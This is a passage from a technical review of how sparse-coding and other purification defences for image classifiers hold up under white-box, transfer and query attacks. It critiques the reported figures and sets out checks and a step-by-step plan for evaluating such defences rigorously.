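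The choice of dictionary is more likely to obfuscate gradients, because the output can jump when an image changes cluster. But an attacker can hold the cluster fixed when computing gradients and still run the real selection on the forward pass. If the layer adjusted its filters to each image, the problem would be non-convex and exact gradients would be harder to compute, but the attacker could still unroll the solver or replace the layer with the identity on the backward pass.

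Obfuscation also can't explain the main results, because those attacks didn't use the STL's gradient. It could matter only against a white-box attacker, and the white-box tests show that such an attacker doesn't need the exact gradient. Slow gradient computation wouldn't make the defence more robust either. Athalye and colleagues point out that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one adds no robustness.

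### The STL under white-box attack

Sun and colleagues ran BPDA on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. They report 38% accuracy for the STL with one dictionary and 42% with clusters, and conclude that the STL is much more robust than other defences that obfuscate gradients. They do not say which approximation of the layer they used or how many steps the attack took.

Sun and colleagues' table compares the STL with five other defences. The figures for four of these exactly match those in Athalye and colleagues' summary table, so Sun and colleagues almost certainly copied them.

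| Defence | Accuracy | Also in Athalye and colleagues' table? | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic activation pruning, which drops units at random | 0% | Yes | Gradients averaged over the random choices |
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 0%* | Yes | BPDA |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure for detecting attacks | 5% | Yes | High-confidence adversarial examples that ignore the detector |
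| PixelDefend | 9%* | Yes | BPDA |
| MagNet | 10% | No | BPDA, according to Sun and colleagues |
| STL, one dictionary | 38%* | No | BPDA |
| STL, clusters | 42%* | No | BPDA |

The caption presents all of these as BPDA results on VGG-16, but at least some are not. Athalye and colleagues did not use BPDA for the pruning or detection results, and their standard CIFAR-10 network was a wide ResNet. The detection method's designers also told them it was never meant to be a defence.

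More importantly, asterisks in both tables mark defences that "propose combining adversarial training". Athalye and colleagues add that their starred figures are for the defence alone, without adversarial training, but Sun and colleagues omit this note. The STL may therefore have been trained with or without adversarial examples for its starred figures.

The 42% accuracy under BPDA probably includes adversarial training. In their appendix, Sun and colleagues describe another white-box attack that leaves 25% accuracy, or 56% with adversarial training, and call it less devastating than BPDA. If the 42% includes adversarial training, the CIFAR-10 results fit that description, because 42% is below 56%. If it doesn't, BPDA would be the weaker attack on CIFAR-10, because 42% is above 25%.

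The comparison with rivals is then unfair, because only the STL uses adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues also tested two of the rivals with adversarial training. Thermometer encoding kept 30% accuracy, and PixelDefend added nothing to the robustness of the adversarially trained network. That network scored 47% on its own at the same budget, five points above the STL with clusters. This gives no sign that the STL adds robustness to adversarial training, though it doesn't prove that the STL reduces robustness, because the networks differ.

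The layer could weaken an adversarially trained network. Projection never increases the ℓ2 length of a perturbation, but it can increase the largest change to a single value. For example, projecting the perturbation (ε, ε) onto the direction (0.8, 0.6) gives (1.12ε, 0.84ε). A classifier trained on perturbations of up to ε could therefore receive larger ones from the layer, unless its training examples also pass through it.

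On ImageNet, accuracy under BPDA falls to about 1%. Sun and colleagues say they used the same settings as Athalye and colleagues, who had reduced two other ImageNet defences to 0% accuracy, one with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 and the other with a relative ℓ2 size of about 0.01. In the black-box tests, the STL kept accuracy at 68–69% against perturbations of relative size 0.06, which is at least as large as either budget. Almost none of the robustness measured in those tests remains when the attacker takes the layer into account.

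Sun and colleagues describe the STL as significantly less susceptible on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Images with fewer pixels and only ten classes may be easier to defend, but much of the difference could come from adversarial training, which they do not mention using on ImageNet.

### Attacking the rebuilt image and its coefficients

The appendix describes two simpler attacks on CIFAR-10, both based on the one-step FGSM. The first perturbs images within the quasi-natural image space. At a relative ℓ2 perturbation size of 0.08, accuracy is 62.5% with the defence and 50.2% without it, compared with 85.7% in the black-box test. The attacker presumably perturbs the rebuilt image, and the layer then removes part of that perturbation. If so, the layer recovers only about 12 points of accuracy.

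The second attack perturbs the coefficients and builds an image from them. At a perturbation size of 0.04, it lowers accuracy to 25.2%, or to 56.3% with adversarial training. The black-box FGSM attack of the same nominal size left accuracy at 87.2%. Sun and colleagues do not specify whether 0.04 is measured on the coefficients or on the image, and small changes to the coefficients of many overlapping atoms can add up to a larger change in the image. Still, the large drop from a one-step attack suggests that perturbations built from the dictionary's own atoms pass through the layer easily, as the theory predicts.

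An attacker could make the coefficient attack stronger. Athalye and colleagues suggest attacking a projection by searching only among images that it leaves unchanged. This does not quite work for the STL because it shrinks its own output again. The attacker can avoid the second shrinkage by keeping the original leftover, x − T(x), and submitting

x′ = x + D_S δ,

where δ changes only the coefficients in use. As long as none of these coefficients reaches zero, the layer's output is exactly T(x) + D_S δ. The attacker can therefore search over δ with an ordinary iterative attack on the classifier, without differentiating the solver at all. Sun and colleagues do not report an attack of this kind, or any iterative version of their coefficient attack.

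### D3 and its random choice of atoms

As long as D3 picks the same atoms s₁, …, s_κ for a patch, in the same order, the derivative of its output is

I − (I − s_κ s_κᵀ) … (I − s₁ s₁ᵀ),

so an attacker can compute exact local gradients here too. However, the derivative gives no warning of the jumps in D3's output when a different atom becomes the best match.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the identity instead. They compute the perturbation from the fine-tuned network's gradients at the rebuilt image and add it to the original image. They say this is the same as BPDA, but it is unclear whether an iterative attack such as DeepFool reruns D3 after every step. If D3 runs only once, at the start, the attack is much weaker than BPDA because it doesn't account for how D3 responds to the perturbation.

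Without randomization, DeepFool lowered ImageNet accuracy to 13.0% and FGSM lowered it to 34.4%. The table gives results for the randomized versions, with perturbations of relative size 0.06. Brackets contain the number of atoms in each dictionary and the number used per patch.

| Randomized D3 | Clean | DeepFool | CW | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (40,000; 5) | 70.8% | 27.5% | 27.1% | 54.5% |
| (10,000; 5) | 69.8% | 31.0% | 30.9% | 55.8% |
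| (10,000; 4) | 68.2% | 34.3% | 34.4% | 56.9% |

Randomization seems to add about 21 points under DeepFool. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute part of D3's advantage over earlier defences to its low effective dimension. That might explain why the deterministic version kept 13% when others had fallen to 0%, but not the 21 points, because both versions use the same number of atoms per patch.

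A more likely explanation is that the attack targets different atoms from the ones D3 will use. D3's first round picks at random between the two best matches in a random fifth of the atoms, so it uses the best match in the whole dictionary in only one run in ten. A gradient computed from one run is therefore based on a rebuilt image that the classifier will almost certainly not receive.

EOT would solve this problem by averaging gradients over several runs of D3. Averaging keeps what the runs share and shrinks the random part by roughly the square root of the number of runs. The attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe does not average gradients, so the 34% could reflect real robustness or just a noisy gradient. Against another defence, which randomly resizes and pads each image, Athalye and colleagues found that EOT reduced accuracy from the reported 32.8% to 0%.

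The headline comparison of 34.4% for D3 with 0% for image quilting has the same weakness, because the two defences faced different attacks. Athalye and colleagues combined EOT with BPDA to break quilting.

D3 did better on an easier task with 50 ImageNet classes, where its most robust randomized version had 70.9% accuracy under DeepFool, compared with 91.7% on clean images. But those tests used the same attack, again without averaging.

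### The sign front end, with and without randomness

The identity approximation can fail badly when a defence's output does not have to resemble its input, as with the 2020 front end of Bakiskan and colleagues. They attacked it on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, averaging gradients over 40 draws of its random choices at each attack step.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.1% |
| Identity in place of the whole front end | 79.5% |
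| Identity in place of the sign step only | 63.7% |
| Smooth stand-in for the sign step | 61.3% |
| Transfer from an adversarially trained network that has no front end | 57.8% |
| Transfer from a system whose decoder reproduces the image | 39.5% |

An attack that treats the whole front end as the identity is almost useless against the original defence. It works much better against a version whose decoder is trained to reproduce the image, lowering accuracy from 80% to 30%. Bakiskan and colleagues therefore built a second system with the same dictionary as the original and an image-reproducing decoder, attacked it using the identity, and found that the resulting images also fooled the original defence.

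Their best direct attack was weaker than even the transfer attack that ignored the front end, although the direct attack used far more information. The 61.3% therefore reflects the quality of the gradients more than the strength of the defence. When they removed the random dropping of coefficients and retrained, accuracy was 76.6% under the direct attack, almost the same as the clean accuracy of 76.9%, but only 34.7% under the transfer attack. Someone who had run only the direct attack would have concluded that removing the randomness made the system nearly immune.

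For the 2021 version, which has no random step and keeps up to 15 coefficients per patch, Bakiskan and colleagues put more work into the stand-ins:

- For the sign step, they tried the identity and smooth curves of different steepness. The identity gave weaker attacks.
- For the selection of the 15 largest coefficients, they tried sending gradients through the top 30, 75 or 150 as well. Including the top 30 generally worked best, probably because it tells the attacker about coefficients that are close to being selected.
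- They also averaged gradients over 40 nearby points, but this lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

The number of random starting points mattered much more than any of these. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Starting points | Steps from each | Gradients sent through | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Top 15 | 57.1% |
| 10 | 40 | Top 15 | 46.9% |
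| 10 | 40 | Top 30 | 44.6% |
| 100 | 40 | Top 15 | 38.4% |
| 100 | 40 | Top 30 | 37.3% |

A single run of 1,000 steps was a far weaker attack than ten runs of 40, although it computed more gradients. This suggests that the attack soon gets stuck, and that restarting elsewhere helps more than continuing. Going from 10 to 100 starting points still lowered the result by 8.5 percentage points, so using more would probably lower the final 37.3% further.

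Combining attacks would probably also lower the measured robust accuracy. With 20 coefficients per patch and 100 starting points, accuracy was 32.6% when gradients passed through only the top 20 coefficients and 37.3% when they passed through the top 40. Extending the gradient strengthened the attack with 15 coefficients but weakened it with 20, so each version may find adversarial examples that the other misses. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack, which gives a lower and more accurate figure than the best single attack.

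The baselines for the 2021 defence are two networks adversarially trained on ℓ∞ perturbations. One of them uses TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness. All the attacks used 40 steps from 100 starting points.

| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.6 | ℓ1, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 43.3% | 52.1% | 20.0% |
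| TRADES | 75.2% | 45.8% | 51.4% | 21.2% |
| Sign front end, 15 coefficients | 85.5% | 37.3% | 60.5% | 47.1% |

These results are the best white-box evidence for an attack-agnostic sparse defence. The front end is six points less accurate than adversarial training on the attack used in that training, but 8 and 27 points more accurate on the others. It is also more accurate on clean images. Bakiskan and colleagues say it performs consistently because every attack has to change the code in the same way, by adding or removing signs.

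The ℓ1 result is less certain than the size of the lead suggests. As written, each step of the attack changes all the pixel values in proportion to the gradient. The most efficient ℓ1 step changes only the few values with the largest gradients, so a better attack could lower every figure in the ℓ1 column, and by different amounts. The comparison also does not show how the front end would perform relative to a network trained on ℓ2 or ℓ1 perturbations, or on several kinds at once.

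### Locally competitive layers

Networks with a single sparse layer based on the Locally Competitive Algorithm (LCA) have done poorly under white-box attack. According to Dibbo and colleagues, the original LCANets for images resisted natural corruptions but were vulnerable to white-box attacks unless the designer knew the exact attack beforehand. They found the same weakness in their tests on recordings of three spoken words. The attack size ε in those tests applies to audio features, so it isn't comparable with the ε values used for images.

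| Attack | Ordinary network | One LCA layer | Several LCA layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 93.9% | 95.0% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 43.9% | 26.1% | 67.9% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 1.7% | 6.2% | 41.4% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 38.2% | 2.8% | 58.8% |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 56.7% |

A single LCA layer raised clean accuracy but made the network much easier to fool with PGD. Sparse coding alone therefore does not protect a network, and it can make the network more vulnerable to an attacker with useful gradients.

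The figures suggesting that more LCA layers solve the problem look suspicious. PGD takes many steps and should be at least as damaging as FGSM, yet at ε = 0.03 accuracy is 56.7% under PGD and 41.4% under FGSM. Tripling the perturbation also lowers accuracy under PGD by only two points. Gradients probably degrade as they pass through several sparse layers, and Dibbo and colleagues do not report trying substitutes for those layers. *LCANets++* thus gives good evidence that one LCA layer is weak, but much poorer evidence that several are strong. *WARP-LCA* (2024), which proposes a faster version of the algorithm, nevertheless credits earlier work on sparse-coding preprocessing with state-of-the-art robustness to adversarial attacks.

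### Sparse coding in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has done little to establish how well defences with convolutional dictionaries withstand white-box attacks. The sparse PCA defence of Steunou and colleagues is a fixed linear map, so an attacker can differentiate it exactly, without a stand-in for the projection, but its white-box results come only from easy tasks.

Qin and colleagues' convolutional sparse code has exact gradients by construction, which would make a white-box attack straightforward, but they tested it only on random noise. With one sparse layer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise was 51.6%, compared with 44.4% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Adjusting λ using 100 unlabelled noisy images raised it to 66.8%. These gains may not carry over to adversarial attacks, which can target the atoms in use. Adjusting λ to incoming images could also let an attacker partly control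 the threshold.

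## Attacks without gradients and other checks on an evaluation

An attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is poor. The direct attacks on the 2020 sign front end were poor, since adversarial images computed on a similar system fooled it much more often than the best direct attack did. Attacks that need no gradient from the defence are a useful check on attacks that do, and researchers have since developed several other ways to test an attack before trusting its result.

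### Transfer attacks

A transfer attack uses adversarial images computed on a substitute network, so hiding the defence's gradients does not stop it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend a substitute as similar as possible to the defended system and trained on the same data. If the defence adds layers to an ordinary network, that network is a good first choice, as is a PGD-trained network. Images that fool several substitutes at once are more likely to fool the defended system too.

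The substitute should also give the wrong label with high confidence, since an image that barely crosses its decision boundary may not cross the target's. DeepFool stops soon after the label changes, and Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, attribute its poor transfer to a JPEG-compression defence to the resulting low confidence. The black-box tests of the STL were also transfer attacks from an ordinary network, so low confidence may be one reason why DeepFool had so little effect there.

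Bakiskan and colleagues list transfer attacks with many substitute models among their tests of the 2021 sign front end, but they give no numerical results. The omission is unfortunate because a transfer attack exposed the weakness of the 2020 version.

### Query attacks

In a query attack, the attacker submits images to the defended system and learns from its outputs. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) defines three realistic restrictions on the attacker: a limited number of queries, access to only part of the output, and access to the label alone. Its attacks produced targeted adversarial examples against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service.

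An attacker who sees the scores can estimate a gradient L′ of the loss L from differences. ZOO (zeroth-order optimization) changes one pixel value at a time by a small amount h:

L′ᵢ ≈ [L(x + h eᵢ) − L(x − h eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ is 1 for pixel value i and 0 elsewhere. NES and SPSA, two other score-based attacks, instead change all the values at once in a random direction u, and average

u · [L(x + σu) − L(x − σu)] / 2σ

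over many directions, where σ sets the size of the change.

Other attacks need only the label. The Boundary attack starts from an image that the system already labels differently and moves towards the original in small random steps, rejecting any step that restores the correct label. HopSkipJump also follows the decision boundary, but it estimates the boundary's direction from the labels of nearby random points. Label-only attacks are slow, but Carlini and colleagues note that a defence is less likely to block them by accident.

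When a purifier g transforms an image x before classification, the attacker observes the classifier's loss at the transformed image, which *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) writes as L(g(x)). If the purifier is deterministic, this is the loss the attacker wants to raise, so the observed values are not misleading. If the purifier is random, the observed loss varies from query to query, even for the same image. According to Carlini and colleagues, random models were the most common reason gradient-free attacks failed.

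A query attack can waste queries even when the purifier is deterministic. Suppose again that an image uses 5% of the atoms in an orthonormal dictionary. The STL's local gradient then lies in a space with 5% of the image's d dimensions. Testing n random orthogonal directions recovers, on average, n/d of the gradient's squared length. An attacker who knows the dictionary can restrict the directions to that smaller space, which raises the share to n/(0.05d), so the same accuracy takes a twentieth of the queries. An off-the-shelf query attack may therefore run out of queries where a better-designed one would not.

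### Query attacks on the sign front end

Bakiskan and colleagues ran three query attacks on CIFAR-10. The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the successful perturbations and, for ZOO, the success rate on 100 images that the system had labelled correctly.

| Defence | Boundary | HopSkipJump | ZOO | ZOO success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 0.88 | 2.08 | 0.89 | 100% |
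| TRADES | 0.91 | 2.00 | 0.93 | 100% |
| Sign front end, 15 coefficients | 3.04 | 3.43 | 0.04 | 7% |

Under the Boundary attack, the front end seems about 3.5 times as robust as adversarial training. But the length of each perturbation the attack finds is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and the white-box results suggest that this limit is loose. The ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 lowered the front end's accuracy from 85.5% to 37.3%, so it succeeded on 56% of the images the system labelled correctly. These perturbations have an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. For the true average distance to be 3.04, the remaining 44% of images would need an average of at least 4.7. The Boundary attack more likely missed many closer adversarial examples.

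The front end's advantage is also smaller under the white-box ℓ2 attack. With perturbations of length 0.6, the front end lost 25 percentage points of accuracy and the adversarially trained network lost 27.

HopSkipJump needed more than twice the Boundary attack's distance against each of the other three networks, so it had probably not converged. Its results are therefore weaker evidence than the Boundary attack's. Under HopSkipJump, the front end's lead over adversarial training falls to a factor of about 1.6.

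ZOO fails because the sign code stays the same unless a coefficient crosses its threshold or enters or leaves the top 15, and changing one pixel value barely moves a coefficient. For an atom of length 1 spread evenly over the 48 numbers in a patch, the threshold is about 0.65, and changing one pixel value by 8/255 moves the coefficient by less than 0.005. If no coefficient is close enough for such a small move to alter the code, x + h eᵢ and x − h eᵢ have the same code, so their losses are equal and ZOO's estimate is exactly zero. An attacker who changes all 48 values together by 8/255, with signs matched to the atom, can move the same coefficient by 0.22.

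Bakiskan and colleagues give essentially this explanation. They acknowledge that the result alone shows only that this kind of attack does not apply to the defence, not that the defence is secure. The seven successful attacks, whose perturbations had an average length of 0.04, were probably on images already very close to a decision boundary.

NES or SPSA would be a better test. If the scale σ of their random changes is large enough, the changes push many coefficients across thresholds, and averaging the results gives a slope even where the loss itself is flat. Carlini and colleagues say SPSA can work on loss surfaces that are difficult to optimize, although it has many settings that are hard to tune. Bakiskan and colleagues do not report results for either attack.

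ZOO should work better on the STL, whose output changes continuously with the input, but it would need a lot of computation. One full gradient estimate takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 300,000 for a 224×224 image, and each query requires solving the coding problem.

### Basic checks and the reasons for them

Carlini and colleagues collected the mistakes they had seen in evaluations and turned them into a checklist. Some of the checks compare attacks whose order is known in advance:

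- Unlimited perturbations must bring accuracy down to zero. An attacker with no limit can simply replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. Even an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same grey square, after which no classifier can do better than guess.
- An iterative attack must do at least as well as a single-step one, because it can take the same step and then improve on it. If it does worse, its step size or its gradients are probably wrong.
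- A gradient-free attack must not beat a gradient-based one, because a white-box attacker has all the information that a black-box attacker has. If it does, the defence is probably obfuscating its gradients. This applies to individual images as well as to averages, so any image that only the gradient-free attack breaks deserves a closer look.
- Doubling the number of steps should not make the attack noticeably stronger. If it does, the attack has not converged.

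These checks reveal problems in the evaluations of other sparse defences. LCANets++ fails the comparison between iterative and single-step attacks, as its PGD and FGSM results showed. The 2021 sign front end passes the first check, since Bakiskan and colleagues found budgets that reduced its accuracy to zero, but the attack they used had not converged. Raising the number of starting points from 10 to 100 lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points at all six settings they tried for the number of coefficients kept per patch.

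For a defence that uses randomness, Carlini and colleagues suggest first holding the random choices constant. If the attack still fails, something other than the randomness is causing the failure, and the evaluator should correct it before restoring the randomness. They also suggest removing the parts of a defence meant to provide security and keeping the rest. If the remaining system still looks robust, some incidental part is probably obstructing the attack.

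They call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient", and warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy all of it.

### A compressive-sensing defence that relied on two checks

Gupta, Chattopadhyay and Yadav (2021), in *Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images*, used two of these checks to argue that their defence does not obfuscate gradients. Compressive sensing recovers a signal from limited or noisy measurements by assuming that the signal is sparse. Their defence treats an image as a sum of a few waves of different frequencies and rebuilds it from 80 coefficients for an MNIST digit, or 300 per colour channel for a CIFAR-10 image. It chooses among four recovery methods, each suited to a different kind of perturbation, by trying them and scoring the residual each leaves. They trained the classifier on clean images, each rebuilt from its largest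 coefficients.

Gupta and colleagues call their attacks white-box, but they computed the adversarial images against the classifier alone and applied the defence afterwards, so the attacks did not account for it. The table gives accuracy after purification.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 84.4% |
| FGSM | 93.9% | 75.3% |
| PGD | 99.8% | 76.0% |
| BIM | 99.7% | 78.7% |
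| CW | 86.5% | 75.5% |

To check that iterative attacks beat single-step ones, they compared PGD with FGSM on 15 images from each dataset. The loss was lower under PGD every time, which they take as a pass. But they do not specify which label they used to measure the loss. A lower loss means a stronger attack if they used the attacker's target label, but a weaker one if they used the correct label.

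The reported accuracy figures suggest a failure. On MNIST, the defended system scored about six points higher under PGD and BIM than under FGSM, and it also scored higher under them than on clean images. Each attack was tested on 1,000 digits, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The CIFAR-10 figures show the same pattern, but the differences are small for a test of 250 images.

For the other check, they removed the limit on the perturbation and found that FGSM and PGD then fooled the classifier on every image. This is weak evidence, because an unlimited perturbation can destroy the picture whether or not the attacker takes the defence into account. If they used the same 15 images, the sample is also small, and success on all 15 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with the attack failing on up to 18% of images. They had also picked images on which their software could produce an adversarial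 example.

They did not compare gradient-based with gradient-free attacks. They left out black-box attacks, reasoning that black-box attackers know less and are generally less effective, but the comparison would have tested that assumption. They also motivate their design with evidence that low-frequency perturbations are especially effective, yet they tested none, arguing that MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are too small to have a varied range of frequencies.

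### AutoAttack and its limits

Many evaluations fail because someone chose poor settings for the attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set iterations, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving.

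The two versions use different losses. The usual choice, cross-entropy, has a gradient close to zero when the network is almost certain of the correct label, and a computer may round it to exactly zero. A defence can cause this just by multiplying all its scores by a large number. The alternative, the difference of logits ratio, is

−(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

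where z_y is the score of the correct label. With scores of 10, 8 and 2 and a correct first label, it is −2/8 = −0.25, and it stays at −0.25 if all three scores are a thousand times larger.

FAB, the third attack, uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that works. Square Attack uses only the classifier's output scores and makes up to 5,000 queries per image. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10 points for 13 of the classifiers. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

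For purifiers, the main limitation is that three of the four attacks need gradients. If a purifier supplies none, the evaluator has to add BPDA or an exact derivative, or rely on Square Attack alone. Pintor and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a JPEG-compression defence combined with a layer that distorts the classifier's scores. They could run Auto-PGD only on the undefended network, and the images it produced left the defended system with 51% or 70% accuracy, depending on the loss. An attack that used BPDA left 1%. (Their text gives 0.01%, but that is impossible with 100 test images, and their table gives 0.01 as a fraction.)

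Random defences cause a similar problem. Against a defence that transforms each image at random, Auto-PGD without averaging reduced accuracy to 12%, while an attack with averaging reduced it to 0%.

AutoAttack now prints warnings when it encounters randomness or zero gradients. RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, also flags a defence if Square Attack beats the gradient-based attacks. Pintor and colleagues point out that this flag can miss flawed evaluations, because black-box attacks have more difficulty finding adversarial examples. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces AutoAttack's hand-picked combination of attacks with one that an algorithm assembles. It builds on the same component attacks, so an evaluator would still have to provide usable gradients for a purifier.

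### Diagnosing a failed attack

Pintor and colleagues look for evidence of failure in the attack's own record. They define six indicators, each with a suggested repair.

| Indicator | Repair |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or computing it gives an error | Use BPDA |
| The loss changes by at least 10% on average between the image and random points very close to it | Average over random choices or nearby points |
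| The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a later, harmless image | Return the best image found |
| The best loss was still improving by at least 1% of its total range over the last ten steps | Use more steps or a different step size |
| The image fools the substitute but not the real defence | Attack a substitute or loss that includes the whole defence |
| The attack fails even without a limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

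The PGD code in four widely used software libraries had the error of returning a later, harmless image. The indicator for substitutes would fire throughout the main tests of the STL, because many of the images that fooled the ordinary network in those tests did not fool the STL.

One of the case studies by Pintor and colleagues is k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network, much as the sign front end keeps only the 15 largest coefficients per patch. The defended network was 67% accurate under its designers' attack. Pintor and colleagues changed the attack to average over 2,000 random points around the image, with a standard deviation of 8/255, return the best image and take more steps. Accuracy fell to 9%, and two indicators still fired, so accuracy could probably fall further.

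Bakiskan and colleagues found that averaging had little effect, but their 40 points differed from the image by at most one attack step (about 1/255), which may be too close for many signs to change. Averaging over more points further from the image is an obvious next attack on their defence.

Indicators can also fire for defences that are probably sound. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD without a limit on six well-regarded defences, and the attack failed on at least two of ten images for each. These failures suggest that a better attack may exist, but they don't show how far it would reduce accuracy. A stronger attack may also succeed even if no indicator fires.

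### Planting an adversarial example

Another way to test an attack is to give it a problem with a known solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, modify the defended system so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then run the original attack on it. For each clean image, they do the following:

1. They draw random points well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly at its limit.
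2. They pass all the points through the defence and every layer of the classifier except the last.
3. They train a new last layer to give one label to the clean image and the inner points, and another to the points at the limit. If it cannot separate them perfectly, they skip the image.
4. They run the original attack. It should succeed, since every point at the limit is now an adversarial example.

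They also try about as many random points as the attack makes queries. If random guessing does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and relaxing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. An attack that doesn't reach that success rate on any version fails the test.

With a pass mark of 95%, the test flagged the original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences, all of which stronger attacks have since broken. In one case, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time because a programming error let the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the error and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test and lowered the defence's accuracy from 60% to at most 1%.

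The two flawed evaluations that passed show what the test can miss. In one, the attack pushed images away from the network's predicted label rather than the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The planted problem cannot reveal this error, because its classifier makes no mistakes on clean images. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. An attack can also fail the test and still break the defence, as four of the improved attacks did.

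The test suits the STL because VGG-16 and ResNet-50 both end in a linear layer that the evaluator can replace. However, the STL removes most of a random perturbation, so the new layer may not be able to separate the inner points from those at the limit. The evaluator could instead place the examples along the atoms that the image already uses, since the STL preserves perturbations in those directions.

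### A full evaluation of an STL-type layer

A plan for testing a layer like the STL can combine these checks with the white-box attacks. The order matters because a failure at one stage can make later results meaningless. Tramèr and colleagues took a similar approach to thirteen defences. They read each paper and its code for possible weaknesses, designed a loss to exploit them, and revised the loss after each attempt.

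1. State the claim and release the code and trained weights. The statement should cover the budget in each distance, whether the filters stay fixed, how the layer picks a dictionary, when the solver stops and whether the classifier had adversarial training. This establishes exactly what would count as breaking the defence.
2. Measure clean accuracy, and test the existing static attacks on a second ordinary network with different weights. The difference between this network and the STL under attack establishes how much of the apparent robustness comes from the layer and not merely from a change of weights.
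3. Set λ close to zero and attack through the layer. It should now return almost exactly the image it receives, so the attack should work about as well as on the classifier alone. If it does not, there is an error in the attack or the code.
4. Restore λ and run PGD with the exact local derivative, the identity and an unrolled solver, using many starting points. Count an image as robust only if it survives all three. Low accuracy establishes that the defence fails. High accuracy establishes nothing until the attack has passed the later checks.
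5. Search directly over the coefficients of the atoms in use, and separately try to make the layer choose the wrong dictionary. The first attack measures how well the classifier copes with perturbations that the layer cannot remove. The second establishes whether the use of several dictionaries creates a weakness of its own.
6. Run transfer attacks from the retrained classifier, from a separately trained copy of the whole system and from a PGD-trained network. Add a score-based and a label-only query attack, including versions that draw their directions from the dictionary. If any of these breaks images that survived the gradient-based attacks, those attacks need more work.
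7. Double the steps and starting points until accuracy stops falling, plot accuracy against the budget until it reaches zero, and check the six indicators. This establishes that the attack is free of the known faults, though not that it is the best possible.
8. Plant adversarial examples, and compare the attack with random guessing. A pass establishes that the attack can find an example through this particular layer when there is one.
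9. Run the same attacks on an adversarially trained network with and without the layer, retraining each version separately. This establishes whether the layer adds any robustness to the main alternative.
10. Repeat the strongest attack at 32, 64, 128 and 224 pixels, at several relative ℓ2 sizes, and on both small and large sets of classes, changing one of these at a time. Only this would test the claim that the STL is robust across resolutions, perturbation sizes and datasets against an attacker who takes the layer into account.

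## What happened when purifiers were attacked again

Several research teams have attacked published purifiers again, with better attacks than the designers used. They did not attack the STL, so its white-box figures are the ones Sun and colleagues measured themselves. But they tested defences that share its main features, including projection onto learned images, sparse coefficients, a classifier retrained on rebuilt images, and an optimization problem solved for each input.

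### MagNet and APE-GAN

Meng and Chen claimed robustness for MagNet only in a grey-box setting, where the attacker knows the classifier's weights and that MagNet is in place, but not the weights of MagNet's autoencoders. MagNet also picks one of several autoencoders at random to clean each image, so that an attacker cannot predict which one it will use.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, broke the defence under these terms. They trained 32 autoencoders, separate from the defender's 16, and looked for the smallest perturbation that produced a chosen wrong label across all 32. They added a loss term to keep MagNet's detectors from rejecting the image as suspicious. Their own copies of the detectors were stricter than the real ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1% instead of 0.1%, so an image that passed the copies was more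 likely to pass the real ones. The table gives the results for 1,000 test images from each dataset.

| Dataset | Defence | Targeted attacks that succeed | Average ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

MagNet made the attack harder, requiring perturbations 37% longer on MNIST and 50% longer on CIFAR-10. But the CIFAR-10 perturbations, with a length of 0.45, were still less than half as long as Sun and colleagues allowed in the smaller of their two settings, about 1.1 on a typical CIFAR-10 image.

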